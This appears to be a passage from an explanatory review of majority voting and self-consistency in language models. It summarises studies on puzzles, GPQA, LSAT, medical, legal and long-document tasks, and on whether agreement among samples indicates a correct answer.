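Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can solve Towers of Hanoi. They used the puzzle to study whether a model can carry out instructions reliably, and deliberately supplied the strategy so that planning errors would not affect the result. Cognizant also describes MAKER as executing a known plan, and lists planning, generating ideas and verification as next steps. A designer may not need a language model for a task with rules this exact.

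The team also ran a small trial on multiplication problems without supplying a plan, although each problem still had one exact answer. GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly split a problem into two simpler ones, and further calls voted on how to split it and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

Business documents are a harder test. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from the software company Lyzr that splits work on invoices, support tickets and contracts into small actions and votes on each. Several cheap models answer, software groups answers with similar meanings, and a language model picks the best answer from the largest group. The company reports 3.4 errors per million actions, compared with 50,000 for a single cheap model.

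This figure is hard to believe. It exactly matches the target of Six Sigma, the quality standard the product is named after. Measuring an error rate that low would take at least hundreds of thousands of actions with known answers, and Patel and colleagues describe their test setup but don't say how many actions they used. The error rate they report for a fixed vote of five, 0.11%, is also almost exactly what their formula for independent errors predicts.

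The full system starts with five samples and draws more only if fewer than three agree. If errors were independent and occurred at the stated rate of 5%, four or more of the first five samples would be wrong about 30 times per million actions. Whenever three of those wrong samples agreed, the system would accept their answer. Reaching 3.4 errors per million would therefore require wrong answers to disagree with each other nearly always. Patel and colleagues say that voting cannot correct errors that all the models share, and that it failed in their tests when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had.

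Meyerson and colleagues similarly require each step in MAKER to be small enough that the model is likely to produce the correct answer and no wrong answer is more likely. They warn that in a long task, one step with an unusually high error rate can make the whole process fail, and they suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that a single unlucky phrasing does not affect every vote. They leave open which important problems people can split into such steps and whether finding the split is practical.

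## On which tasks has voting helped or hurt?

In recent tests, voting over samples from a single model has mostly produced small gains. Voting raised scores by up to five points on law school admission questions and made little difference for most models on radiology cases, but one model gained 15 points on a large set of medical questions. Scores fell in some tests on long documents and on unusual mathematical solutions. Several of these experiments also changed the temperature or how the answer was chosen, so they do not measure the effect of voting alone.

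### Graduate science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model answered each question about 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64, and called it a backfire if the vote's was lower.

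| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy with a vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because the typical gain was larger than the typical loss. On a question the model answers correctly 20% of the time, voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 points, while on one it answers correctly 55% of the time, voting can raise accuracy by up to 45. For example, if voting lowers accuracy from 20% to 10% on 60 questions and raises it from 55% to 75% on another 40, average accuracy rises from 34% to 36%.

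The backfire rate counts a drop in accuracy from 5% to zero the same as a drop of 47 points, so it overstates the damage to a system in which all errors are equally harmful. The rate matters more when someone relies on the answer to a particular question. If voting backfires on that question, the answer is less likely to be right than a single sample would be, and the vote makes the wrong answer look more certain.

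Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions and fixed the predictions before analysing the other 151. On those 151, the backfire rates for the two models were 60.3% and 65.6%. Voting left Qwen's average accuracy on them unchanged at 31.8%, so its overall gain came entirely from the first 47 questions, which were easier for it. Chemistry had the highest backfire rate for both models, at 66.7% and 68.8%. Biology had the lowest, but it included only 19 questions.

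Both models are small, and neither was trained in long reasoning, as newer models are. Llama's accuracy with one sample was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guessed but favoured one option on each four-option question would favour a wrong one about three times in four, and voting would then make a correct answer less likely on most questions. Qwen's result is therefore more informative.

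### Attempts to predict which questions to vote on

A system that knew the best number of samples for each question could avoid most of the losses. Bahuguna used the correct answers to choose the best of seven vote sizes, from 1 to 64, for each question, and calculated that this would raise accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Part of that improvement comes from using the same samples to choose the vote size and to score it. After correcting for this, Bahuguna estimates a gain over a single sample of 10 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

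A real system has to choose without knowing the correct answers, and Bahuguna tried two rules for doing so. One drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed; otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting over 64, and none of the 22 settings tried did meaningfully better. The rule reduced the average number of samples from 64 to 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

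This rule's design helps explain the result. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 samples will usually return the same answer, so the rule mostly reaches the same decisions with fewer samples. It could have improved accuracy only if strong agreement had been a good sign of correctness, but on questions where at least three quarters of all samples agreed, the most common answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

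The other rule accepted the most common of four answers if the model's token probabilities were fairly high on average, and otherwise used a vote over 64 answers. It also matched the full vote almost exactly. Only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a response was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then looked at the model's certainty on the answer token alone. The model was still extremely certain in samples that disagreed with the majority, typically giving the letter it chose odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. Across questions, correct samples were slightly more likely than incorrect ones to have high certainty. Among samples for the same question, Bahuguna detected no difference, so this measure could not be used to decide which of two conflicting answers to trust.

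### Reasoning models and frontier models

Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models through a paid online service, but one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem by running open models directly. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so the two modes can be compared within the same model. Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks.

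Reasoning reduced the number of questions on which a vote was likely to fail. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B got fewer than half of its samples right on 47.0% of questions without reasoning and 33.9% with it. The average share of such questions across both models and all five benchmarks fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Reasoning also made the remaining wrong samples more likely to agree (see the next section).

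On competition mathematics, voting removed about a quarter of the errors made by both reasoning models and other models. It added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) has the clearest results for the leading models of 2025. Eight models answered 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice exam in logic and reading. Ku compared the first of five samples with a vote over all five. The table also includes a second baseline from another experiment, in which the same models answered each of these questions once.

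| Model | Separate single run | First of five samples | Vote over five | Errors corrected by the vote | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 14 | 2 |
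| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 11 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 99 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 |

Ku considers the stronger models' gains too small to matter and says that these models repeat their errors in every sample. The figures for GPT-5 only partly support this. Its first sample got 28 questions wrong and the vote got 10 wrong, a reduction of nearly two thirds, which would be worth having in a high-stakes setting. But for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the separate single run was almost as accurate as the vote. The first of the five samples may have been unusually poor, and the real benefit for these four models could be close to zero.

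The two small models gained more, but voting also replaced many of their correct answers with wrong ones. For the 7B model, it corrected 98 errors and introduced 58. A system that switched from one sample to a vote would therefore fail on fewer cases, but some of those would be cases it previously got right.

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found a similar ceiling in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of the MATH-500 problems with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. A second model read the samples and picked the most consistent answer, rather than counting votes. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 samples, or one of the 250 questions it was tested on.

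All these models predate GPT-6 Astra. On tests this easy, even a perfect vote could add only a few points, and the results are weak evidence of how voting would perform on problems that current models still often get wrong.

### Long documents

A lawyer or doctor may need an answer that depends on one passage in a long file. Language models often make better use of information at the beginning or end of a long input than information in the middle, which researchers call position bias. The model gets the same file in the same order for every sample, so if it overlooks a passage in one sample, it will probably overlook it in others.

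Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets of long documents, with average lengths from about 3,600 to 18,400 words. The models answered questions or wrote summaries, with eight samples for each task. Voting gave a statistically significant improvement over a single answer in only three of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. The largest of these improvements was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score rose from 20.9 to 25.5 out of 100 on questions that combine facts from several documents.

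Only one of the seven datasets used a plain majority vote. That dataset had 2,086 multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, and voting did not significantly improve any model's results on it. For the other six, GPT-4o read the eight samples and chose the best one, because summaries and free-form answers rarely match exactly. The results on those six therefore depend on GPT-4o's judgement as well as the value of extra samples.

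The evidence that extra samples harmed summaries is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Scores based on word overlap with a reference summary fell significantly in 19 of 24 cases, but GPT-4o's quality grades fell significantly in only five. The single answers used greedy decoding and the samples used a temperature of 1.0, so some of the loss may come from more random writing. Byerly and Khashabi suggest researching sampling methods that offset position bias. One simple method to test would be changing the order of the documents between samples.

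### Checking mathematical steps

One of the largest reported losses from voting occurred when models checked other people's work. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, gave models worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. An ordinary solution begins by subtracting 2x from both sides, while an unusual one might begin by doubling both sides, which is unnecessary but valid. The models had to judge whether each solution's final answer was right and whether every step was valid, and to identify the first wrong step, if any.

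When sampled once per solution, the open model GPT-OSS 20B correctly judged the final answer for 97.7% of ordinary solutions and 76.3% of unusual ones. With a majority vote over seven samples, these figures fell to 85.8% and 32.0%. Voting also lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning on unusual solutions, by 37 and 43 percentage points. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models treat unfamiliar steps as errors and that voting reinforces this tendency.

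However, the single answers were deterministic, while the voting samples used a temperature of 0.3. When a vote over seven samples is wrong, at most three of the samples are right. The vote was wrong on 68% of the unusual solutions. Even if three samples were right on each of those and all seven were right on the rest, the samples' average accuracy would be 61%. At least 15 of the 44 points that GPT-OSS 20B lost therefore came from the change in sampling, or from some other difference between the two runs, rather than from voting.

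The voted judgements were also inconsistent. Voting labelled 81% of the entirely valid unusual solutions as invalid, but it also labelled 96% of them as having no wrong step, so at least 77% must have received contradictory judgements. The software counted votes on each of the three judgements separately, so the winning judgements could contradict each other even though the single answers showed almost no sign of contradiction. MAKER, the puzzle system described in the previous section, avoided this risk by counting votes for the move and the resulting position together.

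Voting worked much better for a version of Qwen3-14B that Mazdarani and Toxtli trained on 27,000 labelled solutions, both ordinary and unusual. Its accuracy at locating the first error in unusual solutions rose from 44.9% with one answer to 81.7% with a vote. After the same training, voting still lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on the final answer from 73.3% to 63.9%.

### Legal safety questions

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions built from public legal materials in mainland China and Hong Kong, covering subjects such as domestic violence, housing, privacy and employment. Cao and colleagues drew five answers per question from each model and report that majority voting improved the results of the high-performing models.

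The gain for the best models is probably small. GPT-4o answered 80.3% of questions correctly when sampled once, and at least three of its five sampled answers were correct on 82.8%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 80.5% and 81.1%. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the test, because language models had converted much of the legal material into multiple-choice form, and people who checked a sample of the questions judged only 89.8% to be correct. It is also easier to vote on a multiple-choice question about a tenant's rights than on advice to the tenant, because the question's possible answers are fixed in advance.

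### Medical questions and cases

Clinical studies report a few large gains from voting and several effects close to zero. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) tested Google's open Gemma 3 models and MedGemma, a version with extra medical training. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models on 94 diagnostic cases with images. The table shows some of their results.

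| Test | Model | Samples in vote | One sample | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,663 medical questions | MedGemma 27B | 5 | 61.7% | 76.9% |
| 7,663 medical questions | Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 58.4% | 61.2% |
| 7,663 medical questions | Gemma 3 1B | 5 | 27.7% | 27.3% |
| 655 specialist exam questions | MedGemma 27B | 5 | 54.5% | 57.3% |
| 655 specialist exam questions | Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 53.6% | 52.1% |
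| 1,000 research questions, abstract supplied | MedGemma 27B | 5 | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| 1,000 research questions, abstract supplied | MedGemma 4B | 5 | 56.2% | 74.3% |
| 94 ultrasound-based cases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 48.9% | 55.3% |
| 94 ultrasound-based cases | GPT-5 | 20 | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| 94 ultrasound-based cases | Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 74.5% | 72.3% |

With voting, MedGemma 27B gained 15 points on the large question set, but its changes on the specialist exam and the research questions were within the margin of error. Even on the large set, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula found a better use of extra computation than voting. The model scored 80.1% when they made it continue a single line of reasoning for about 1,000 tokens.

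The 18-point gain for MedGemma 4B depends on the choice of baseline. The model scored 73.1% on the research questions when it answered directly, but only 56.2% when asked to reason step by step. Voting over five reasoned answers raised the score to 74.3%. Not asking for reasoning would have avoided nearly all the errors that voting removed.

In the ultrasound study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed six more cases correctly with voting, a statistically significant change. It reached this level with 10 samples and gained nothing from another 10. Han and colleagues found no significant change for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro with one sample was still far more accurate than Claude with 20, so choosing a better model would have helped more than voting. The effect was also small in the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, where voting added less than a point on average.

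In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, GPT-5.4 Thinking assessed each of 30 cases in three separate sessions, and the researchers took the majority treatment recommendation as its decision. They meant this to resemble a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. But all three recommendations came from the same model, so the vote did not combine different kinds of training, as a meeting between a surgeon and an oncologist does.

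### Consistent models and medical errors

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, give a reason for caution about preferring a model that rarely contradicts itself, as a designer might if voting is meant to remove unstable answers. They call a model self-consistent if it accepts its own earlier work. For instance, they ask a model to write an example of a medical concept, then ask the same model whether the example is valid. Wang and colleagues use "self-consistency" in a different sense, and the experiment involved no majority votes.

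Mancoridis and Hitzig compared 10 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on medical errors that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of these errors, even after adjusting for their scores on a standard medical exam. By the study's estimate, a model with perfect self-consistency would have about three times the odds of repeating an error as one whose self-consistency was no better than chance. The actual differences between models were much smaller.

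Models that were more self-consistent made more errors, but a given model was not significantly more error-prone on the concepts where it was more self-consistent. With only 10 models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern, such as a tendency to say yes whenever asked if an answer is acceptable. The study does not show that consistency causes medical errors, but it does count against treating a model's agreement with itself as evidence that its advice is safe.

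### What separates the gains from the losses

On the same 7,663 medical questions, voting added 15 points for MedGemma 27B and fewer than three for Gemma 3 27B, so the subject of the questions does not explain the difference. Difficulty explains only part of it. When a model's accuracy is near 100%, there are few errors left to correct, and when it is near chance, the correct answer is seldom the most common one. But results were mixed for models between these extremes.

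Whether voting helps depends mostly on whether a model's wrong samples differ from one another or agree on one answer. In Althoubi's experiments, when most samples for a question were right, voting produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time. When only a minority were right, the correct answer still won about 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others. Voting is therefore risky almost exclusively on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

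On the tests where voting hurt or didn't help, the samples often all had the same reason to err. GPQA has wrong options written to look plausible, every sample can miss the same passage in a long document, and an unusual solution looks wrong to the model each time it reads it. Voting did better where some samples reasoned incorrectly and others didn't, as with MedGemma 4B on the research questions.

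A designer can check whether voting helps or hurts on a task by drawing many samples for each of a set of cases with known answers. A large vote will beat a single sample on average only if the correct answer is the most common one in a larger share of those cases than a single sample gets right. For a high-stakes system, the designer should make the same comparison separately for the cases where an error would do serious harm.

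## Does agreement among samples show that an answer is right?

Agreement among samples shows that a model is likely to give the same answer again, not that the answer is correct. Answers with high agreement are usually more accurate than those with low agreement, but the difference can be small. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to a hard science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

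### What the vote share measures

With many samples, the leading answer's vote share settles near the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, picture the samples as a bar chart with one bar per answer. Agreement is the height of the tallest bar, while correctness depends on which answer that bar represents. Judged by agreement, a model that is right 60% of the time therefore looks less reliable than one that always gives the same wrong answer.

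Small votes also make a model's answers look more consistent than they are, because part of the winner's lead is due to chance. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In a vote of five, the winner gets 69% of the votes on average, and it gets at least four votes three times in eight. Khanbayov and Kurban describe a measure without this bias, the fraction of all pairs of samples that agree. In the example, it averages 50%, the true chance that two samples match. Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about what the model would answer next, since an answer with a probability of 82% will win all of 15 samples about one time in 20.

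High agreement can guarantee a correct answer only if the model's errors are spread out. If no wrong answer ever accounts for more than half of the model's errors on a question, no wrong answer can have a probability above 50%, so any answer above that level must be right. If all the errors on a question are the same wrong answer, no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right. Khanbayov and Kurban measured this spread in three models that answer questions about charts. Where the most likely answer was wrong, it accounted for a median of 67% to 75% of the errors. On half of these questions the errors were even more concentrated, and a user cannot tell which questions those are.

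### What the winning answer leaves out

A vote that returns only the winning answer discards the vote counts. The table shows three hypothetical votes of ten samples. Its last column gives semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the samples spread over different meanings. To calculate it, software groups samples that mean the same thing and computes −Σ p × ln p, where p is the share of samples in each group.

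| Votes for each answer | Winner's share | Top-two gap | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100 points | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 20 points | 0.67 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 50 points | 1.23 |

The winner's share of the vote distinguishes a unanimous result from a divided one, but it doesn't show how the losing votes are split. If six of ten samples give the same answer, the other four might all agree on a second answer or each give a different one. Four votes for the same answer suggest a serious rival, which could be a tempting mistake or a second reading of the question. Four different answers look more like unrelated slips. The entropy is higher when the four answers differ, even though the winner's lead is also larger, so a reviewer would learn more from the full tally than from any single number.

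Majority voting can hide ambiguity in a question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a question about the most common type of rock in Earth's crust, which is granite on the continents and mafic rock on the ocean floor. If seven samples answer granite and three answer mafic rock, a vote returns granite and discards the only sign that the question has two readings. If all ten samples assume the continental crust, the second reading never appears, and the question looks settled. The same could happen with a question about the usual dose of a drug if every sample assumed an adult patient.

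Disagreement is also harder to interpret when a question is ambiguous. "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to an anagram or dyslexia, so samples that split between those answers may all be right. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six measures of uncertainty and found that the measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. They also cite a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that consistency-based measures did little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

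Models may repeat the same wrong answer because the question is ambiguous, because they reproduce a common misconception, or because the answer key is wrong. In tests reported in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), models mostly gave the same wrong answer across paraphrases on 60% to 75% of questions. The paper suggests that those questions are inherently ambiguous, but someone has to read them to rule out the other two causes.

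### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model repeats it in every sample. When a model's greedy answer to a question was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent only if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer. They judged two answers to mean the same if a language-inference test found that each implied the other.

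Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The models date from 2024 and the questions were short and factual, so the trend may not hold for the reasoning models of 2026.

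The team then tested how well common warning signals could pick out the errors, using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

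| Warning signal | AUROC, errors that varied | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

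Semantic entropy did worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors because the samples for these errors hardly vary, while the samples for correct answers sometimes do. Suppose every self-consistent error and 80% of correct answers have an entropy of zero. Each error then ties with 80% of the correct answers and has lower entropy than the other 20%, which gives an AUROC of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for chance.

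That part of the result follows largely from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. The other signals also became less accurate, even though they do not compare samples, which is better evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to tell from correct answers. Adding a second model helped because the two models seldom made the same errors, which the next section examines. A few of the errors may also be valid answers to another reading of the question, since Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the questions in the trivia set are ambiguous.

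Unanimous errors also occur in diffusion language models, which fill in and revise a whole passage over many steps rather than writing one token at a time. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identifies 78 cases in which such models settled firmly on a wrong answer, about 13% of all their wrong results. In 77 of the 78, all 20 runs gave the same answer.

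### High agreement on hard questions

Ding's audit used 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected for an assignment. Each participant tested two models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, or two ways of prompting one of them, and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

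Ding calculated the rank correlation between the vote share and whether the majority answer was right, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was positive for all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally lower on GPQA, which has only four options per question, so wrong samples have few ways to differ. The table shows the GPQA results, with the last column calculated from the other three.

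| Model | Majority answer right, all results | Results with at least 80% agreement | Right when agreement was at least 80% | Right when agreement was lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | about 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 59% | 61% | about 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason in steps | 58% | 59% | 72% | about 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | about 35% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of these models, but its consistency was a weak sign that an answer was right. Strong agreement among its samples would raise a user's estimate that the answer was right only from 48% to 52%, compared with 58% to 72% for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning. On 28% of the questions that participants put to GPT-4.1, every participant who tried the question got a wrong answer with high agreement, so those errors were not due to one particular prompt or set of samples.

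Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding took 48 of the questions and drew 50 samples from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with the options in their original order and in two random orders. A model choosing by content would keep the same majority answer when the options moved, but GPT-4.1 did so on only 56% of questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

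GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options, which is harder to explain. The correct answer was equally likely to be A, B, C or D in the original order, so avoiding D should have lowered the model's accuracy about as much before shuffling as after. With only 48 questions, chance may account for part of the drop.

The audit has other weaknesses. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and a minority of the GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini on 48 questions, using recorded versions and a single prompt. Each model answered 48% correctly, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 mini did so on 63%.

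A small check on newer Anthropic models found similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten samples on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find the source of the agreement on wrong answers. They simulated independent samples drawn from fixed answer probabilities for each question, such as a 70% chance of option C. These simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong GPQA answers and 59% to 78% on AIME. In new tests of five open models with one standard procedure, the simulations reproduced nearly all of the agreement. The unexplained part in Ding's data may reflect differences between the participants' prompts.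 Either way, most of the agreement would remain even if the samples were fully independent.

### Unanimous answers in contract review

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined unanimity on a task closer to real high-stakes work. Models read confidentiality agreements and judged whether each contract supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. Each model judged one statement for each of 93 contracts, and answered 12 times per statement, three times for each of four versions of the request. The models were Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev, a cheap and fast system that chooses among fixed options. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's published totals.

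| Model | Contracts with 12 identical answers | Share of those that were right | Share of single answers right on the other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 84 of 93 | 80% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 of 93 | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 of 93 | 89% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 92% | 51% |

Within each model, unanimous answers were right far more often than answers on contracts where the samples disagreed. Comparing models by how often they were unanimous would have been misleading, because Jev was unanimous most often but its unanimous answers were the least accurate. Thirteen of its 17 unanimous errors were about statements that the contract did not mention. Even for Claude Sonnet 5, about one unanimous answer in 13 was wrong, which would be too many for a lawyer to rely on the answers without checking them.

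Voting could not correct those errors because none of the answers was right. Voting over three differently worded requests changed accuracy on the 93 contracts by between −1.0 and +0.4 points, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning at length before answering affects how far a model's errors agree. To measure this in the Qwen3 models, with reasoning on and off, Althoubi used the collision index, which is the chance that two different wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

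C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers.

Suppose two of eight samples are right. If four of the six wrong samples answer 12, one answers 15 and one answers 20, the index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4, and 12 wins the vote four to two. If all six wrong samples differ, the index is 0 and the correct answer wins with two votes. The model is equally accurate in both cases, and the result changes only because its errors are distributed differently.

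Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons, which covered two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, by a median of 0.13. On GPQA Diamond, the index for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.65 to 0.77. On MATH-500, which has open-ended answers, the same model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so their errors fell on fewer and harder questions, where samples might share a wrong answer even without reasoning. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such questions, and the index rose in all nine. Many of the individual differences were within the margin of error, so the evidence rests on their consistent direction, and it comes from two models in the same family.

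Althoubi found that reasoning had only a small net effect on voting because it affected voting in two opposing ways. With reasoning, wrong samples agreed more often, which made them harder to outvote. But reasoning also left far fewer questions on which most samples were wrong, and those are almost the only questions where a wrong answer can win. On MATH-500, the two effects roughly balanced.

### Weighting votes by confidence

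In confidence-weighted voting, each sample's vote counts in proportion to a score such as the probability of its answer token or the length of its reasoning. Three correct samples can then outvote five that agree on a wrong answer, if their scores are high enough. Althoubi tested six such scores, and a learned combination of them, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 resulting tests showed a statistically significant improvement over plain voting.

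Weighting rarely changed the result. To win a five-three vote, the three minority samples need an average weight more than 1.67 times that of the other five, and few scores differ that much. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time. In the 1,010 cases where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, which raised overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

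The scores are also poor guides to which sample is right. Bahuguna's attempts to use token probabilities failed because samples with conflicting answers had similar probabilities. Althoubi found that in Qwen3-8B, after controlling for the other scores, a higher answer-token probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on. This is probably because a long chain of reasoning has already determined the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability reflects how strongly the reasoning points to that answer, whether or not it is right.

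These tests used votes of eight samples in which every sample kept some weight, so they did not cover methods that discard doubtful samples, as MAKER did with overlong responses.

### Where agreement is still useful

Agreement was nevertheless the best single signal of correctness in Althoubi's tests. Its AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 for each model when Althoubi pooled the five benchmarks. Pooling probably inflates these figures, because agreement also separates easy benchmarks from hard ones. On GPQA Diamond alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. A learned combination of six signals did no better than agreement on benchmarks it had not been trained on. Zhang, Tang and colleagues, who call agreement "graded evidence, not certification", found a similar range of 0.61 to 0.85.

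Agreement works best as a signal when a model's samples often disagree and the question has many possible wrong answers. On a four-option test, a model can be right by luck, and no score based on its own output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi estimates that Gemma 3 12B knew the answers to only 18% of the GPQA questions and that just over half of its correct samples were lucky guesses.

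Low agreement is often more informative than high agreement. For every model in Ding's GPQA results, an answer with less than 80% agreement was more likely to be wrong than right. Disagreement can therefore mark cases for closer attention. Agreement can also save computation. In a simulation on Ding's data, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples than a fixed vote of 50, with the same error rate.

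A designer can make agreement more informative by changing an irrelevant detail between samples. Khanbayov and Kurban redrew each chart in eight styles with the same data and asked three models about each version. For every model, agreement across the redrawn charts predicted correctness better than agreement across eight samples from one chart. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question between samples would similarly make a model that favors one position give different answers.

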